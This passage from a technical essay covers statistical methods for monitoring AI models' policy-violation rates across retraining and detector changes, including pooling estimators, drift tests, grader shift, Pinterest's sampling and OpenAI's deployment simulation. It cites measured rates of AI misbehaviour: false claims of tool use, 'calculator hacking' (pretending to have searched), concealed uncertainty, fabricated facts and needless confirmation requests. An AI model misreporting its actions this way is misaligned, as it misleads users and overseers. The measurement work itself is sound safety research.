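Kallus, Saito and Uehara (2020), in *Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies*, call this a dilemma and resolve it by finding an estimator that is at least as precise as both when there is enough data. It combines the balance heuristic with an outcome model, which for this purpose would predict the probability q(o) that an output is a violation:

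estimate = (1/T) × sum of q(o) over all outputs + sum of [y(o) − q(o)] / [s_1(o) + … + s_T(o)] over reviewed outputs

The outcome model supplies a prediction for every output, reviewed or not, and the reviewed cases correct its errors. Kallus and colleagues proved that, given an accurate outcome model and a large sample, no well-behaved estimator can have a lower variance than this one. Knowing which logger produced each record doesn't lower this minimum. That makes sense if the loggers all drew on one population, because then the label on a record gives no information about how often such cases occur. But a developer who has retrained the model needs to know the date of each reviewed case, which these estimators treat as redundant.

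A good outcome model is hard to build when violations are rare. In *Variational Approach to Optimal IPS Estimator for Multi-logger Off-Policy Evaluation*, Huh and Seo (2026) do not use one. They derive the weights that minimise the variance within a class that includes simple pooling, the balance heuristic and precision weighting. In *Optimal multiple importance sampling*, Kondapaneni, Vévoda and colleagues (2019) had earlier derived minimum-variance weights for graphics, some of them negative.

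Huh and Seo's estimator adds a correction, built from the loggers' probabilities, to the balance heuristic. With K loggers, the analyst has to estimate only a K × K table of averages and K other averages. On four standard classification datasets, the estimator had a lower error than older estimators that don't use outcome models in all 276 comparisons with known probabilities, and in 262 with estimated probabilities. The theoretical guarantee applies to large samples with known probabilities, and the paper doesn't analyse small samples.

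All three papers assume that every logger's records come from one distribution of situations. Their experiments satisfy this by design. Kallus and colleagues, for example, split a single dataset between the loggers, as did Huh and Seo. The assumption is fairly natural for a website, where the company updates its rules while the visitors stay much the same from month to month. It is much less natural for a monitored AI model, because the situations are the model's own outputs and the company retrains the model. The literature on combining loggers mostly takes this fourth premise for granted, except for a newer group of estimators designed for changing environments.

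The premise is safest when the loggers run at the same time. He, Xia and colleagues (2019) had this case in mind in *Off-policy Learning for Multiple Loggers*, since websites often run several experiments in parallel. A developer who randomly divided one month's outputs between the old and new detectors could pool the two sets of reviews with the balance heuristic without worrying about drift. If the detectors instead ran one after another, each with its own model, drift could affect the pooled estimate.

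### What the estimates describe after retraining

Without the fourth premise, simple pooling still estimates the average number of violations per period. Its target population is an equal mixture of all the periods' outputs. If prevalence rose or fell, the estimate will on average lie between the highest and lowest true values.

The balance heuristic estimates the number of violations in a composite population, in which output o has the frequency

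composite frequency of o = [s_1(o) × P_1(o) + … + s_T(o) × P_T(o)] / [s_1(o) + … + s_T(o)]

This is a weighted average of how often o occurred in each period. Each period's weight is s_t(o), its chance of reviewing o, so the estimate for any region of outputs leans towards the period whose detector covered that region best. The weights don't depend on the review date, so the newest period gets more weight only where its detector was better. If traffic also differs between periods, each weight is s_t(o) times the number of outputs in that period.

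The composite can differ greatly from any real month. Suppose the old model's 1,000 violations in month one are all invented quotations, and the new model's 1,000 in month two are all false reports of having used a tool. Each month's detector flags every violation of the kind that month's model produces and none of the other kind. Experts read every flagged output and a random 1% of the rest. Prevalence hasn't changed, and simple pooling correctly gives 1,000 on average. The balance heuristic counts invented quotations almost entirely at their month-one frequency and false tool reports almost entirely at their month-two frequency, so it gives 990 of each, or 1,980 in total, nearly double the true number in either month. If each detector instead flagged only the kind of violation that the other month's model produced, the balance heuristic would give about 20.

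So the composite is generally not a mixture of the two months, and its frequencies need not add up to 100%. The example also shows that a constant total number of violations is enough for simple pooling, while the balance heuristic generally has a stricter requirement: the number must stay constant within every group of outputs that share the same inclusion probabilities. The balance heuristic gets its extra precision by relying more heavily on the fourth premise.

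### The two-month example

In the running example, the inclusion probabilities divide violations into three groups. Both detectors flag some violations, only the new detector flags others, and neither flags the rest.

| Violations | Month one | Month two | Combined probability | Weight of month one | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both detectors | 1,000 | 260 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 50% | 630 |
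| Flagged by the new detector only | 800 | 640 | 0.01 + 1 = 1.01 | 1% | 642 |
| Flagged by neither | 200 | 100 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 | 50% | 150 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,000 | | | 1,422 |

The columns for months one and two show the number of violations that each detector would flag or miss, and the last column shows the balance heuristic's average estimate. The estimated total of about 1,422 is 42% above the new model's true total of 1,000. It is lower than the 1,500 from simple pooling because month one gets almost no weight among the violations that only the new detector flags. In the other two groups, the months have equal weight.

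The next table compares the estimates. We treat each month's outputs as fixed, so the standard errors reflect only random sampling. The 95% intervals are for a typical sample, in which the estimate equals its long-run average.

| Estimate of violations per month | Average | Standard error | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month two alone | 1,000 | 99.5 | 805 to 1,195 |
| Simple pooling | 1,500 | 165 | 1,177 to 1,823 |
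| Balance heuristic | 1,422 | 86 | 1,253 to 1,591 |
| Precision weighting | 1,091 | 95 | 905 to 1,277 |

The balance heuristic has the smallest standard error, as expected, so a developer who chose an estimator on that basis would choose it, but its interval excludes the true value by a wide margin. No random sample would bring the estimate to the true value. Even if neither month's sample contained any violations, the estimate would be about 1,264, because 630 comes from the fully reviewed outputs that both detectors flag and 634 from the additional violations the new detector found in month two.

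Precision weighting looks much better only because the better detector came second. It gives month two ten times the weight of month one because the new detector left fewer violations to the random sample. If the developer had used the better detector in month one and then switched to the worse one, perhaps to save computation, month one would get 79% of the weight and the estimate would average about 1,787. In practice the developer would also have to estimate the weights. Whenever month two's random sample contained no violations, its estimated sampling variance would be zero and month two would get all the weight.

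An outcome model doesn't fix the problem. Even if the model predicted every expert's verdict correctly, the estimator of Kallus and colleagues would give 1,500, the average of the two months, with no sampling error. That is further from the truth than the plain balance heuristic's estimate. Huh and Seo's correction averages zero when all the loggers draw on one population, but after retraining it can add an error of its own.

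The relaxed version of the second premise can also cause errors here. Suppose the developer stopped taking a random sample in month two to reduce the number of reviews. The month-two cases would then contain no information about violations that the new detector misses, and an estimate from month two alone would be 900, which obviously leaves those violations out. The balance heuristic would estimate them entirely from the old model's outputs, adding 200 violations where the new model makes 100, and would give a total of about 1,472. The developer would see no sign of the error in the calculation, because every violation had a chance of review in at least one month.

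### When a period average is the right target

A developer may reasonably want an average over both months. If a regulator asks how many violations users encountered over the two months, the answer is 3,000, or 1,500 a month, and month one's cases belong in the estimate. The economics paper *What Are We Weighting For?* recommends deciding what to estimate before deciding how to weight the data. Simple pooling gives an unbiased estimate of the two-month average without the fourth premise.

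The American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million addresses a year, is a well-known example of pooling data over time. Small areas have too few responses in one year for a reliable estimate, so the Bureau pools five years. The Census Bureau's *Period Estimates in the American Community Survey* (2022) explains that the results describe the whole period and not any date within it. This difference matters most when conditions change abruptly. The Bureau warned that its 2016–2020 estimates could not measure the full impact of the pandemic on communities during 2020, because most of the data came from earlier years. Likewise, a year of reviewed cases that ends a month after retraining mostly describes the old model.

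An average also doesn't show the direction of change. In a Census Bureau example, an area averages 2,500 children in poverty over three years. The number might have stayed at 2,500 each year, or it might have fallen from 4,000 to 2,000 to 1,500.

An expert panel reviewed the Bureau's plans in National Academies Press' *Weighting and Interpreting ACS Multiyear Estimates*. The panel thought that for most purposes users would prefer an estimate for the latest year, if the data could support one. As an example, it gave five successive years weights of 0.06, 0.08, 0.14, 0.25 and 0.47. Compared with equal weights, these reduce the bias of an estimate for the latest year but raise its variance by 56%. If the true value has stayed constant, equal weights are best, and the estimate applies to any year in the period. The Bureau chose the period average because it needed one set of weights for all its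 statistics, and weights aimed at a single year would have seriously biased some of them. The panel accepted this reasoning but noted that it leaves users with the burden of interpretation.

A developer who wants a period average should state the weights used. In *Cumulating/Combining Population Surveys*, the survey statistician Leslie Kish (1999) wrote about combining repeated surveys of the "same" population, and the quotation marks are his. According to Vieira's (2022) review of weighting methods, Kish suggested weighting surveys either equally or in proportion to sample size. For AI outputs, weighting months equally gives the average across months, while weighting them by traffic gives the average across outputs. Weighting by the number of reviews is harder to defend because the result then depends on how many experts were available each month.

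The panel raised a similar concern about the Bureau's method, which pools five years of responses before adjusting them to match population totals. Pooling first gives better control over age, sex and race but doesn't ensure that each year has its proper share, whereas dividing each year's existing weights by five would. For the 2020–2024 estimates, the Bureau had to treat the 2020 responses separately because of non-response problems during the pandemic. The Census Bureau's *American Community Survey Multiyear Accuracy of the Data* describes how, at that stage of the weighting, the Bureau fixed 2020's share at one fifth and the other four years' combined share at four fifths.

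No such statement is possible for the balance heuristic, because it weights each month differently for each kind of violation. In the running example, its composite contains 600 X violations, halfway between the 1,000 in month one and the 200 in month two, so month one has a weight of 50%. The composite contains about 822 Y violations, which gives month one a weight of only 11%. These weights depend on the detectors, so adjusting a threshold would change them. A developer who wants a period average should therefore use simple pooling with declared weights and accept the larger standard error.

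### What older data is worth

Another common defence of pooling is that more data must help, which is partly right. Suppose the new model had been running in both months, so that each month had 200 X and 800 Y violations, and only the detector had changed. The balance heuristic would then give 1,000 on average with a standard error of about 70, compared with 99.5 for month two alone. Adding month one's cases would improve the estimate as much as doubling month two's random sample, which would take another 9,900 reviews. A developer whose experts read 50 cases a week would find that saving hard to give up.

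But older data reduces only the sampling error, and after retraining it adds a bias that more reviews cannot remove. A fair comparison must include both, so it uses the root-mean-square error, which combines them into one typical distance from the truth. This error is 99.5 for month two alone, about 430 for the balance heuristic and about 527 for simple pooling. Adding 19,900 correctly weighted reviews would make the developer's typical error more than four times as large.

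Larger samples make the pooled interval more misleading. With ten times the traffic and the same sampling rates, the true number would be 10,000 and the balance heuristic estimate would average about 14,216, which is still 42% too high. Its relative standard error would shrink by a factor of about three, so the true number would be more than 15 standard errors from the average estimate instead of about five.

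Pooling can still improve the estimate if the outputs change slightly. In the case where only the detector changed, pooling reduced the standard error from 99.5 to 70 violations, and a bias of about 70 violations would cancel that gain. Pooling therefore helps only if drift shifts the estimate by less than about 7% of the true number. A shift that small is hard to detect from month two's cases alone, because the estimate based on them has a standard error of about 10%.

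## Testing for drift when model and detector have both been updated

To decide whether older reviews are still worth using, the developer has to find out how much the outputs have changed, using a test that a new detector alone cannot trigger. The developer can check the measurement by comparing weighted estimates of the same month's violations under both selection rules, and can measure the change in outputs by comparing weighted estimates for two different months, each made under the selection rule used that month.

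### One month under two selection rules

Suppose that in month two the developer runs the old and new detectors side by side and draws a separate review sample for each, consisting of everything that detector flags plus a random 1% of the rest. With the old detector, experts see the 260 violations it flags and, on average, 7.4 of the 740 it misses. Each randomly sampled violation counts as 100, so the estimated total averages 260 + 740 = 1,000. The new detector flags 900 violations and misses 100, so its estimate averages 900 + 100 = 1,000. Drift cannot make the two averages differ, because both samples come from the same outputs.

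A gap larger than chance would explain therefore points to a fault in the weighting. Let r_v(o) be the inclusion probability that the developer recorded for output o under rule v, and let s_v(o) be the true one. The weighted estimate is then, on average,

N × sum over o of P(o) × y(o) × s_v(o) / r_v(o)

The ratio of the two probabilities is 1 if the records are correct. If the rule can never select certain outputs, their s_v(o) is zero and the estimate omits their violations.

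If a fault halves the random sample to 0.5% of unflagged outputs while the weights still assume 1%, the old rule's estimate falls to 260 + 370 = 630 and the new rule's to 900 + 50 = 950. The gap of 320 shows that something is wrong, but it understates the old rule's error because the fault lowered both estimates. Violations that neither rule can select create no gap. Anthropic's unlogged contractor chats, for example, would have been missing from both estimates.

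Comparing weighted totals with known totals finds many such faults sooner and needs no experts. The weighted sample should reproduce totals the developer can count directly, such as all outputs in the month or all outputs from one product. If half the random sample were missing, the weighted total would be 10,000 + 4,950 × 100 = 505,000 outputs instead of 1,000,000.

### Two months, each under its own rule

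The weighted estimates average 2,000 for month one and 1,000 for month two, regardless of which detector ran in each month. The difference between these averages is the change in the model's outputs, provided the grader applies the same standard in both months.

Small lapses by the grader matter a great deal when violations are rare. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to forbidden content, and they give the formula for a grader that makes mistakes:

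measured prevalence = share of violations recognised × prevalence + share of harmless outputs mislabelled × (1 − prevalence)

If the grader made no mistakes in month one but mislabelled one harmless output in a thousand in month two, it would add 999 false violations to the 1,000 real ones. The estimates would then be 2,000 for month one and 1,999 for month two, so they would no longer show that real violations had halved.

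The usual safeguard is to have the old and new graders judge the same stored cases. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had three pairs of successive open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on a constructed test set, but on a wider pool the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the pool the same score, although it wrote a different justification for each proposal. A developer can recalibrate a grader that has become uniformly more lenient, but recalibration can't recover distinctions between proposals that received the same score. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 gradings to distinguish these cases before the new grader is used.

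Jiapeng Li (2026) points out in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* that a grader's results on stored cases depend only on the grader and those cases, so they can't show whether the new model's outputs fool the grader more often. A developer with an AI grader therefore also needs experts to check a random sample of the grader's verdicts on the new outputs.

Even with a perfect grader, the fall of 1,000 does not prove that retraining worked, because users may have sent different prompts. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (2022) describes a test for whether data have changed among cases that share a context, while allowing the mix of contexts to change. Using the prompt's topic as the context, the developer could test whether outputs differ on the topics that users raised in month two. This would only partly solve the problem, because prompts on the same topic can still vary a lot.

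### Flag rates and precision

Many teams watch the detector's own statistics instead, since running the review queue already produces them. In the running example, the flag rate is 1% in both months, even though the model's violations halved and the detector's recall rose from 50% to 90%.

Precision, the share of flagged outputs that experts confirm, fell from 10% to 9%. That looks like a slightly worse detector, when in fact a much better one had fewer violations to find. The formula shows why precision is so hard to read:

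precision = prevalence × recall / flag rate

Prevalence depends on the monitored model, while recall and the flag rate depend on both the model and the detector. If the new detector had flagged 10,000 of the old model's outputs, its precision would have been 18%.

### The frozen-detector fallacy

If a developer keeps one detector fixed and attributes any change in its counts to the model, the result depends on which detector they keep, as the counts for the four pairings of model and detector showed. The third detector in this table is hypothetical.

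| Detector kept fixed | X violations caught | Y violations caught | Flagged, old model | Flagged, new model | Apparent fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 90% | 10% | 1,000 | 260 | 74% |
| New | 90% | 90% | 1,800 | 900 | 50% |
| Hypothetical | 10% | 90% | 1,000 | 740 | 26% |

The true fall is 50%. The new detector measures this correctly because it catches both types equally well. A detector that catches one type better than the other can be right only by coincidence, if the mix of types stays the same or the errors cancel.

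Jiapeng Li divides the error of such comparisons into two parts, following classical work on misclassification. Experts have already removed the false positives here, so the formula becomes

change in flagged violations = old recall × change in violations + change in recall × new violations

For the old detector this is 50% × (−1,000) + (26% − 50%) × 1,000 = −500 − 240 = −740. The 500 is the real improvement as measured by a detector that catches half of all violations. The other 240 are violations that the new model still produces and that the detector would have flagged if its recall had stayed at 50%. The detector's recall can change even when its parameters don't, because recall also depends on which violations the model produces.

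The effect is large in practice. Jiapeng Li had three fixed AI judges assess code patches by 35 versions of a coding agent on 250 tasks, and compared their verdicts with the software's test results. The judges accepted many failed patches, and for one judge the rate ranged from 7.5% to 95% across agents. On the same tasks, judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. The three judges' verdicts showed an improvement of 10 to 16 points from Claude Opus 4 to 4.5, while the tests showed 4 points, with an interval that included zero.

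A fixed judge is still useful for detecting large differences. The three judges' rankings of the 35 agents broadly agreed with the tests, and in the 20 comparisons of successive versions, no judge's scores showed a significant improvement where the tests showed a significant decline, or vice versa. However, on a benchmark of customer-service tasks, one judge confidently reversed a nine-point gap between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the official score does not count.

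When a fixed detector misses a new model's violations, they end up among the outputs it passes as safe. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), a method for monitoring safety classifiers, checks those outputs for this kind of drift.

### Tests that compare flagged outputs

Another common approach is a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data plausibly come from the same distribution. When the test is applied to flagged outputs, a change in the detector can produce a positive result as readily as a change in the model. Suppose the developer had changed only the detector. Type X would make up 90% of the violations flagged in month one, but only 50% in month two. With at least a thousand violations in each set, any reasonable test would almost certainly report a difference, even though the model was still producing equal numbers of both types.

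Bellot and van der Schaar, in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test with Selection Bias*, illustrate the same mistake with a hypothetical job programme. Highly educated men volunteered for it more often than highly educated women, so an ordinary test found that the programme led to different incomes for the two sexes. Their test gives more weight to people whose education is comparable across the groups, and it found no significant difference. They have to estimate the weights from data, but a developer who has logged the selection rule can compute them. If the model hadn't changed, inverse-probability weighting would restore the mix to half X and half Y in both months.

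Weighting requires every output to have some chance of review, which corresponds to Bellot and van der Schaar's result that no unbiased test is possible without enough comparable cases in both groups. Very large weights also make a test unreliable because a few data points can then dominate all the others, as *Statistical Testing under Distributional Shifts* (2021) illustrates. Analysts therefore often cap the weights. Bellot and van der Schaar use a default cap of 10, but in the running example that cap would change the estimates from 2,000 and 1,000 to 1,100 and 910, making a 50% fall look like 17%.

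The alternative is to test only the random baseline sample plus a random 1% of the flagged outputs, so that every output has the same chance of inclusion. This needs no weights but discards most of the violations experts have confirmed. For questions that don't require an expert, such as whether answers have become longer, the developer can compare random samples from the full logs instead of reviewed cases. Such a test also detects harmless changes, which retraining nearly always causes.

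Some recent methods divide a change in performance among its causes. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) separates a change in the inputs from a change in how outcomes depend on them, then looks for the subgroups that each change affects most. *TRACE* (2026) bounds the difference in error between an old and a new model with four terms, one for the change of model, one for the change of inputs, and one for how well each of the two models generalises from its training data. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), written for credit scoring, tests whether a different mix of borrowers or different inputs explain a decline and attributes the rest to the model.

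None of these breakdowns has a term for a change in selection. If a developer applied them to flagged cases, the effect of a new detector would appear under one of the other terms. In the credit-scoring method, it could easily end up in the remainder and be blamed on the model. The breakdowns might still help explain a change in the weighted estimates. Another difficulty is that most existing methods require the analyst to specify a structure in advance, such as a known causal graph, according to *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025).

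### How large a change the developer could detect

The valid comparisons are often imprecise. In the running example, all the uncertainty comes from violations that the detector in use doesn't flag. Each of these has a 1% chance of review, so it adds 0.99 / 0.01 = 99 to the variance of the estimate. There are 1,000 such violations in month one and 100 in month two, so the difference between the months has a standard error of the square root of 1,100 × 99, or 330.

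In the same-month check, the old detector leaves 740 of the new model's violations unflagged and the new detector leaves 100. With separate random samples, the standard error is the square root of 840 × 99, or about 288. The next table gives, under the normal approximation, the chance that a two-sided test at the 5% level detects each effect and the effect size it would detect 80% of the time.

| Effect | True size | Standard error | Chance of detection | Detectable 80% of the time |
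|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in all violations | 1,000 | 330 | 86% | 925 |
| Fall in X violations | 800 | 109 | almost 100% | 305 |
| Fall in Y violations | 200 | 311 | 10% | 873 |
| Error in one rule, same-month check | 200 | 288 | 11% | 808 |

Even though the model's violations have halved, the developer would miss the improvement about one time in seven. If the developer tested only the completed random sample, experts would find about 20 violations in month one and 10 in month two, and the chance of detecting the fall would drop to 45%.

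Nearly all the evidence concerns type X. Both detectors catch X violations well, so the developer has almost complete counts of them. For type Y, month one's estimate depends on about nine violations in the random sample. A typical 95% interval for the change in Y violations would run from a fall of about 810 to a rise of about 410, so the developer could not rule out that the new model was considerably worse at avoiding them.

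The same-month check would miss an error of 200 violations, a fifth of the month's true total, about 89% of the time. Using one random draw for both rules would lower the standard error to about 252, because the 100 violations that neither detector flags would then add the same amount to both estimates. With separate samples, experts would have to read about 140,000 unflagged outputs (14% of them) for each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting an error of 200. Agreement between the two estimates is therefore weak evidence that the inclusion probabilities are right, so the check against known totals is worth running as well.

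A developer who finds no significant change should publish the smallest change that the test would probably have detected. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this for changes in model behaviour, and also gives the number of extra questions needed to detect smaller changes. In its experiments, a single overall score would have missed a change confined to particular dimensions of behaviour, which is another reason to report X and Y separately.

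### Pinterest's daily samples

Pinterest has much more labelling capacity. Its system has run daily for over a year, with an AI model as the grader. The target is the share of views that go to violating content:

prevalence = sum of C_j × Y_j / sum of C_j

where C_j is the number of views that item j received that day, and Y_j is 1 if the item breaks the policy and 0 otherwise. An existing safety model gives each item a risk score s_j. In production, an item's chance of selection on each draw, p_j, is proportional to

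C_j × (s_j + ε)

The small constant ε keeps low-scoring items within reach of the sample, and an item without a score can receive the day's median. The score affects only the chance of selection, never the label. The estimate divides both totals by the selection probabilities:

estimated prevalence = [sum of C_j × Y_j / p_j] / [sum of C_j / p_j] over all sampled items

This is the Hansen–Hurwitz ratio estimator, a relative of the Horvitz–Thompson estimate for samples in which the same item can come up twice.

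Dobi and colleagues compared risk-weighted sampling with sampling by views alone over a year of daily runs. They also calculated the smallest weekly change in prevalence, relative to the policy area's average, that each configuration would detect 80% of the time.

| Policy area | Violations per label, compared with sampling by views | Labels per day | Detectable weekly change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 times | 50,000 | 6.0% |
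| B | 11.4 times | 100,000 | 6.5% |
| C | 10.8 times | 10,000 | 5.0% |

Area C has the fewest labels and the smallest detectable change. The areas differ in prevalence and in the quality of the risk scores, and Pinterest keeps the absolute figures confidential, so another developer cannot infer how many labels it would need. The calculation compares two seven-day averages and treats the daily errors as independent. Dobi and colleagues call this the best case and check it against past fluctuations.

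Relying more heavily on the risk score can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation with 10,000 labels and a prevalence of about 0.5%, weighting by the score made the interval 46% narrower than weighting by views alone. Weighting by the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as weighting by the score itself. Although a fifth of the items sampled this way were violations, a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate.

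Whenever Pinterest updates the model that produces the risk scores, it computes prevalence for the same period with both the old and the new scores, and optionally with no scores. It then confirms that the estimates agree within their statistical uncertainty. The first version of the paper by Dobi and colleagues, from February 2026, gave no results from this check. The revised version reports that the updates have modestly changed the width of the intervals without shifting the estimated prevalence, but it gives no figures. A simulation also supports the idea that changing the scores affects the width of the interval with little effect on the estimate. When Dobi and colleagues made the scores much worse at separating violations from harmless items, the interval became 63% wider while the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true prevalence.

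The strength of the production result as evidence depends on sample size. If Pinterest compared two separate samples from a single day, the smallest detectable difference would be the weekly figure times the square root of seven, or roughly 13% to 17% of prevalence. A smaller error in the weights could go unnoticed at each update.

### Testing every day

Pinterest alerts an employee when a weekly shift exceeds the minimum detectable size. A team that repeats a test every day is more likely to get a false alarm by chance. In *Who Drifted*, Yitao Li (2026) measured this effect for a common way of monitoring an AI grader, in which its recent scores are compared with human labels after every new observation, using a test at the 5% significance level. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated runs in which nothing had changed.

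Yitao Li's alternative works like a series of bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. The stake starts at 1 and cannot grow on average while the hypothesis is true, so the chance that it ever reaches 10 is at most 10%, however often the team checks. On the same data, this method gave false alarms in 3% of runs. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar guarantee for an alarm that should sound only when the error rate has risen by more than a tolerated amount. Its method combines a few true labels with many that a model generates.

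Yitao Li also gives a way to identify which component changed. One series of bets follows the product's scores, and another follows the grader's scores on 200 stored cases with human labels. If the second series raises an alarm before the first, or within a set number of items afterwards, Li attributes the change to the grader. When a stricter prompt made the grader harsher, this rule correctly identified the grader as the cause in 110 of 120 runs.

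The result depends on checking the stored cases often enough. In another experiment, Yitao Li simulated a harsher grader but used only 50 stored cases and had the grader score one after every 20 items instead of every 5. In 48 of the 60 runs in which only the grader had changed, the alarm for the product came so much earlier than the alarm for the grader that the rule wrongly attributed the change to the product.

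## Replaying earlier prompts through the new model

The fall from 2,000 to 1,000 violations may have come from retraining, a change in users' prompts, or both. To find out how much each contributed, the developer can have the new model answer month one's prompts and apply the same grader to both models' answers, so that only the model differs.

In the earlier notation, the rate of violations in such a replay is

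r(new → old) = sum over prompts x of Q_old(x) × [sum over outputs o of M_new(o | x) × y(o)]

where Q_old describes the old model's prompts and M_new the new model's answers. The arrow runs from the model that answers to the model whose users supplied the prompts. The formula has no inclusion probability because the grader reads every regenerated answer, so a new detector cannot affect the result. And since the new model produces fresh answers, replay can reveal failures that the old model never made, which reweighting the old outputs could not do.

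If the fall in X violations came entirely from a change in prompts, the replay would give 1,000 X and 800 Y violations, or 1,800 in total. Retraining would then account for a fall of 200, and the change in prompts for the other 800. If the replay instead gave 1,000 violations in total, retraining would account for the whole fall.

The developer would need an AI grader to judge about 750,000 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference between rates of 0.18% and 0.20% (1,800 and 2,000 per million).

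### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI call their version of this method deployment simulation. They sample user messages uniformly from recent ChatGPT conversations and keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message. This part is the *prefix*. The unreleased candidate model then writes the next answer. An automated audit searches the answers for new kinds of misbehaviour, and graders with fixed instructions measure how often each known kind occurs. After release, the team applies the same graders to the model's real traffic and compares the measured rates with the forecast rates.

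Besides the 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, the study used about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, or 1.3 million in all. It excluded conversations with business customers, API users, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, as well as any conversation with attached files. The forecasts therefore cover only part of OpenAI's traffic.

For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts of the rates of all 20 kinds of misbehaviour in advance. After the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes, it revised the forecasts using a more realistic simulation. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

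### How good the forecasts were

The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. For nine kinds of disallowed content, the team could compare it with OpenAI's usual test, a set of challenging prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Over three releases, there were 27 changes in the rates of such content, 13 of them by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of those 13, and the challenging prompts 7. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were on extremist content, where that test had found no failures by any of the models and so showed no change. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times, neither much better than chance.

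Forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of category and release. Some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, so even a forecast that only preserves this order will correlate well with the outcome. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that each rate would stay the same as under GPT-5.2.

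The preregistered test made that comparison more carefully. It scored each forecast p by how improbable it made the observed count of K violations in N answers:

score = −[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N

A lower score is better. The simulation scored better than the previous rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, so the test gave no support to the hypothesis that simulation beats assuming no change. A few categories largely determined this result, as some of the rates per 100,000 answers show:

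| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's success with false statements about tools almost exactly offset its failure with fabricated facts. Most of the remaining shortfall came from *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but acts as if it had searched. The simulation forecast that this behaviour would almost disappear, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

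Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better in the categories that mattered most, those whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Its forecast was closer to the new rate than the previous rate was in 8 of these 11 categories, compared with 3 of the other 9. This is some evidence for the simulation, but a developer learns which categories changed that much only after release. The comparison also favours the simulation, because the previous rate is bound to be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in all 11 categories.

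In 6 of 9 categories, the simulation beat forecasts based on the challenging prompts (p = 0.047). The team does not count this as confirmation because it had corrected an error in those forecasts after seeing the outcomes.

There is less evidence that the audit for new kinds of misbehaviour works. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the team found that an audit of simulated answers would have revealed it before release. It is the only new kind of misbehaviour the team knows of in the ChatGPT traffic from these deployments, so there has been only one known case for the audit to catch.

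### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users' conversations have changed or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate these errors, the team compared three rates for GPT-5.4:

1. r(5.4 → 5.2), the original forecast, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic.
2. r(5.4 → 5.4), a second simulation, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own traffic.
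3. r(5.4), the rate observed when GPT-5.4 was in service.

The two simulations share a model and an environment, so they differ only in their prefixes. The second simulation and the observed rate share a model and a source of prefixes, so they differ only in the environment, meaning the software and tools around the model. The total error is the product of the two:

r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2) = [r(5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4 → 5.2)]

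The two errors can cancel. If the environment halved a rate and the older prefixes doubled it, the forecast would be correct despite both errors. A developer who checked only the total error would then trust a simulation that might fail at the next release.

The largest errors came mainly from the environment. The team calculates that with a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The total error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight.

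One likely reason is that a change in prefixes affects a rate only through the mix of conversations. For such a change to raise the rate tenfold, the conversations that provoke the behaviour would have to become about ten times as common, which is unlikely within a few months if most users stay the same. A fault in the environment, however, can affect every conversation at once. For instance, if the browser tool works differently in the simulation, the model may rarely have a chance to misuse it. Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was that they generated answers with different software from that used to serve users, which they have since corrected.

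The second simulation needs prefixes from the new model's traffic, so the developer can run it only after release. Before release, the developer can replay the old model on its own traffic and compare the two models' simulated rates. If the environment halves both rates, their ratio is still correct. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, uses this method. GPT-5.5's simulated rates differed from the observed rates by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as deception. OpenAI then compared the simulated rates of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version of the new model, with those of GPT-5.5, and forecast about 40% more disallowed sexual content and about 30% fewer false claims of having completed a task.

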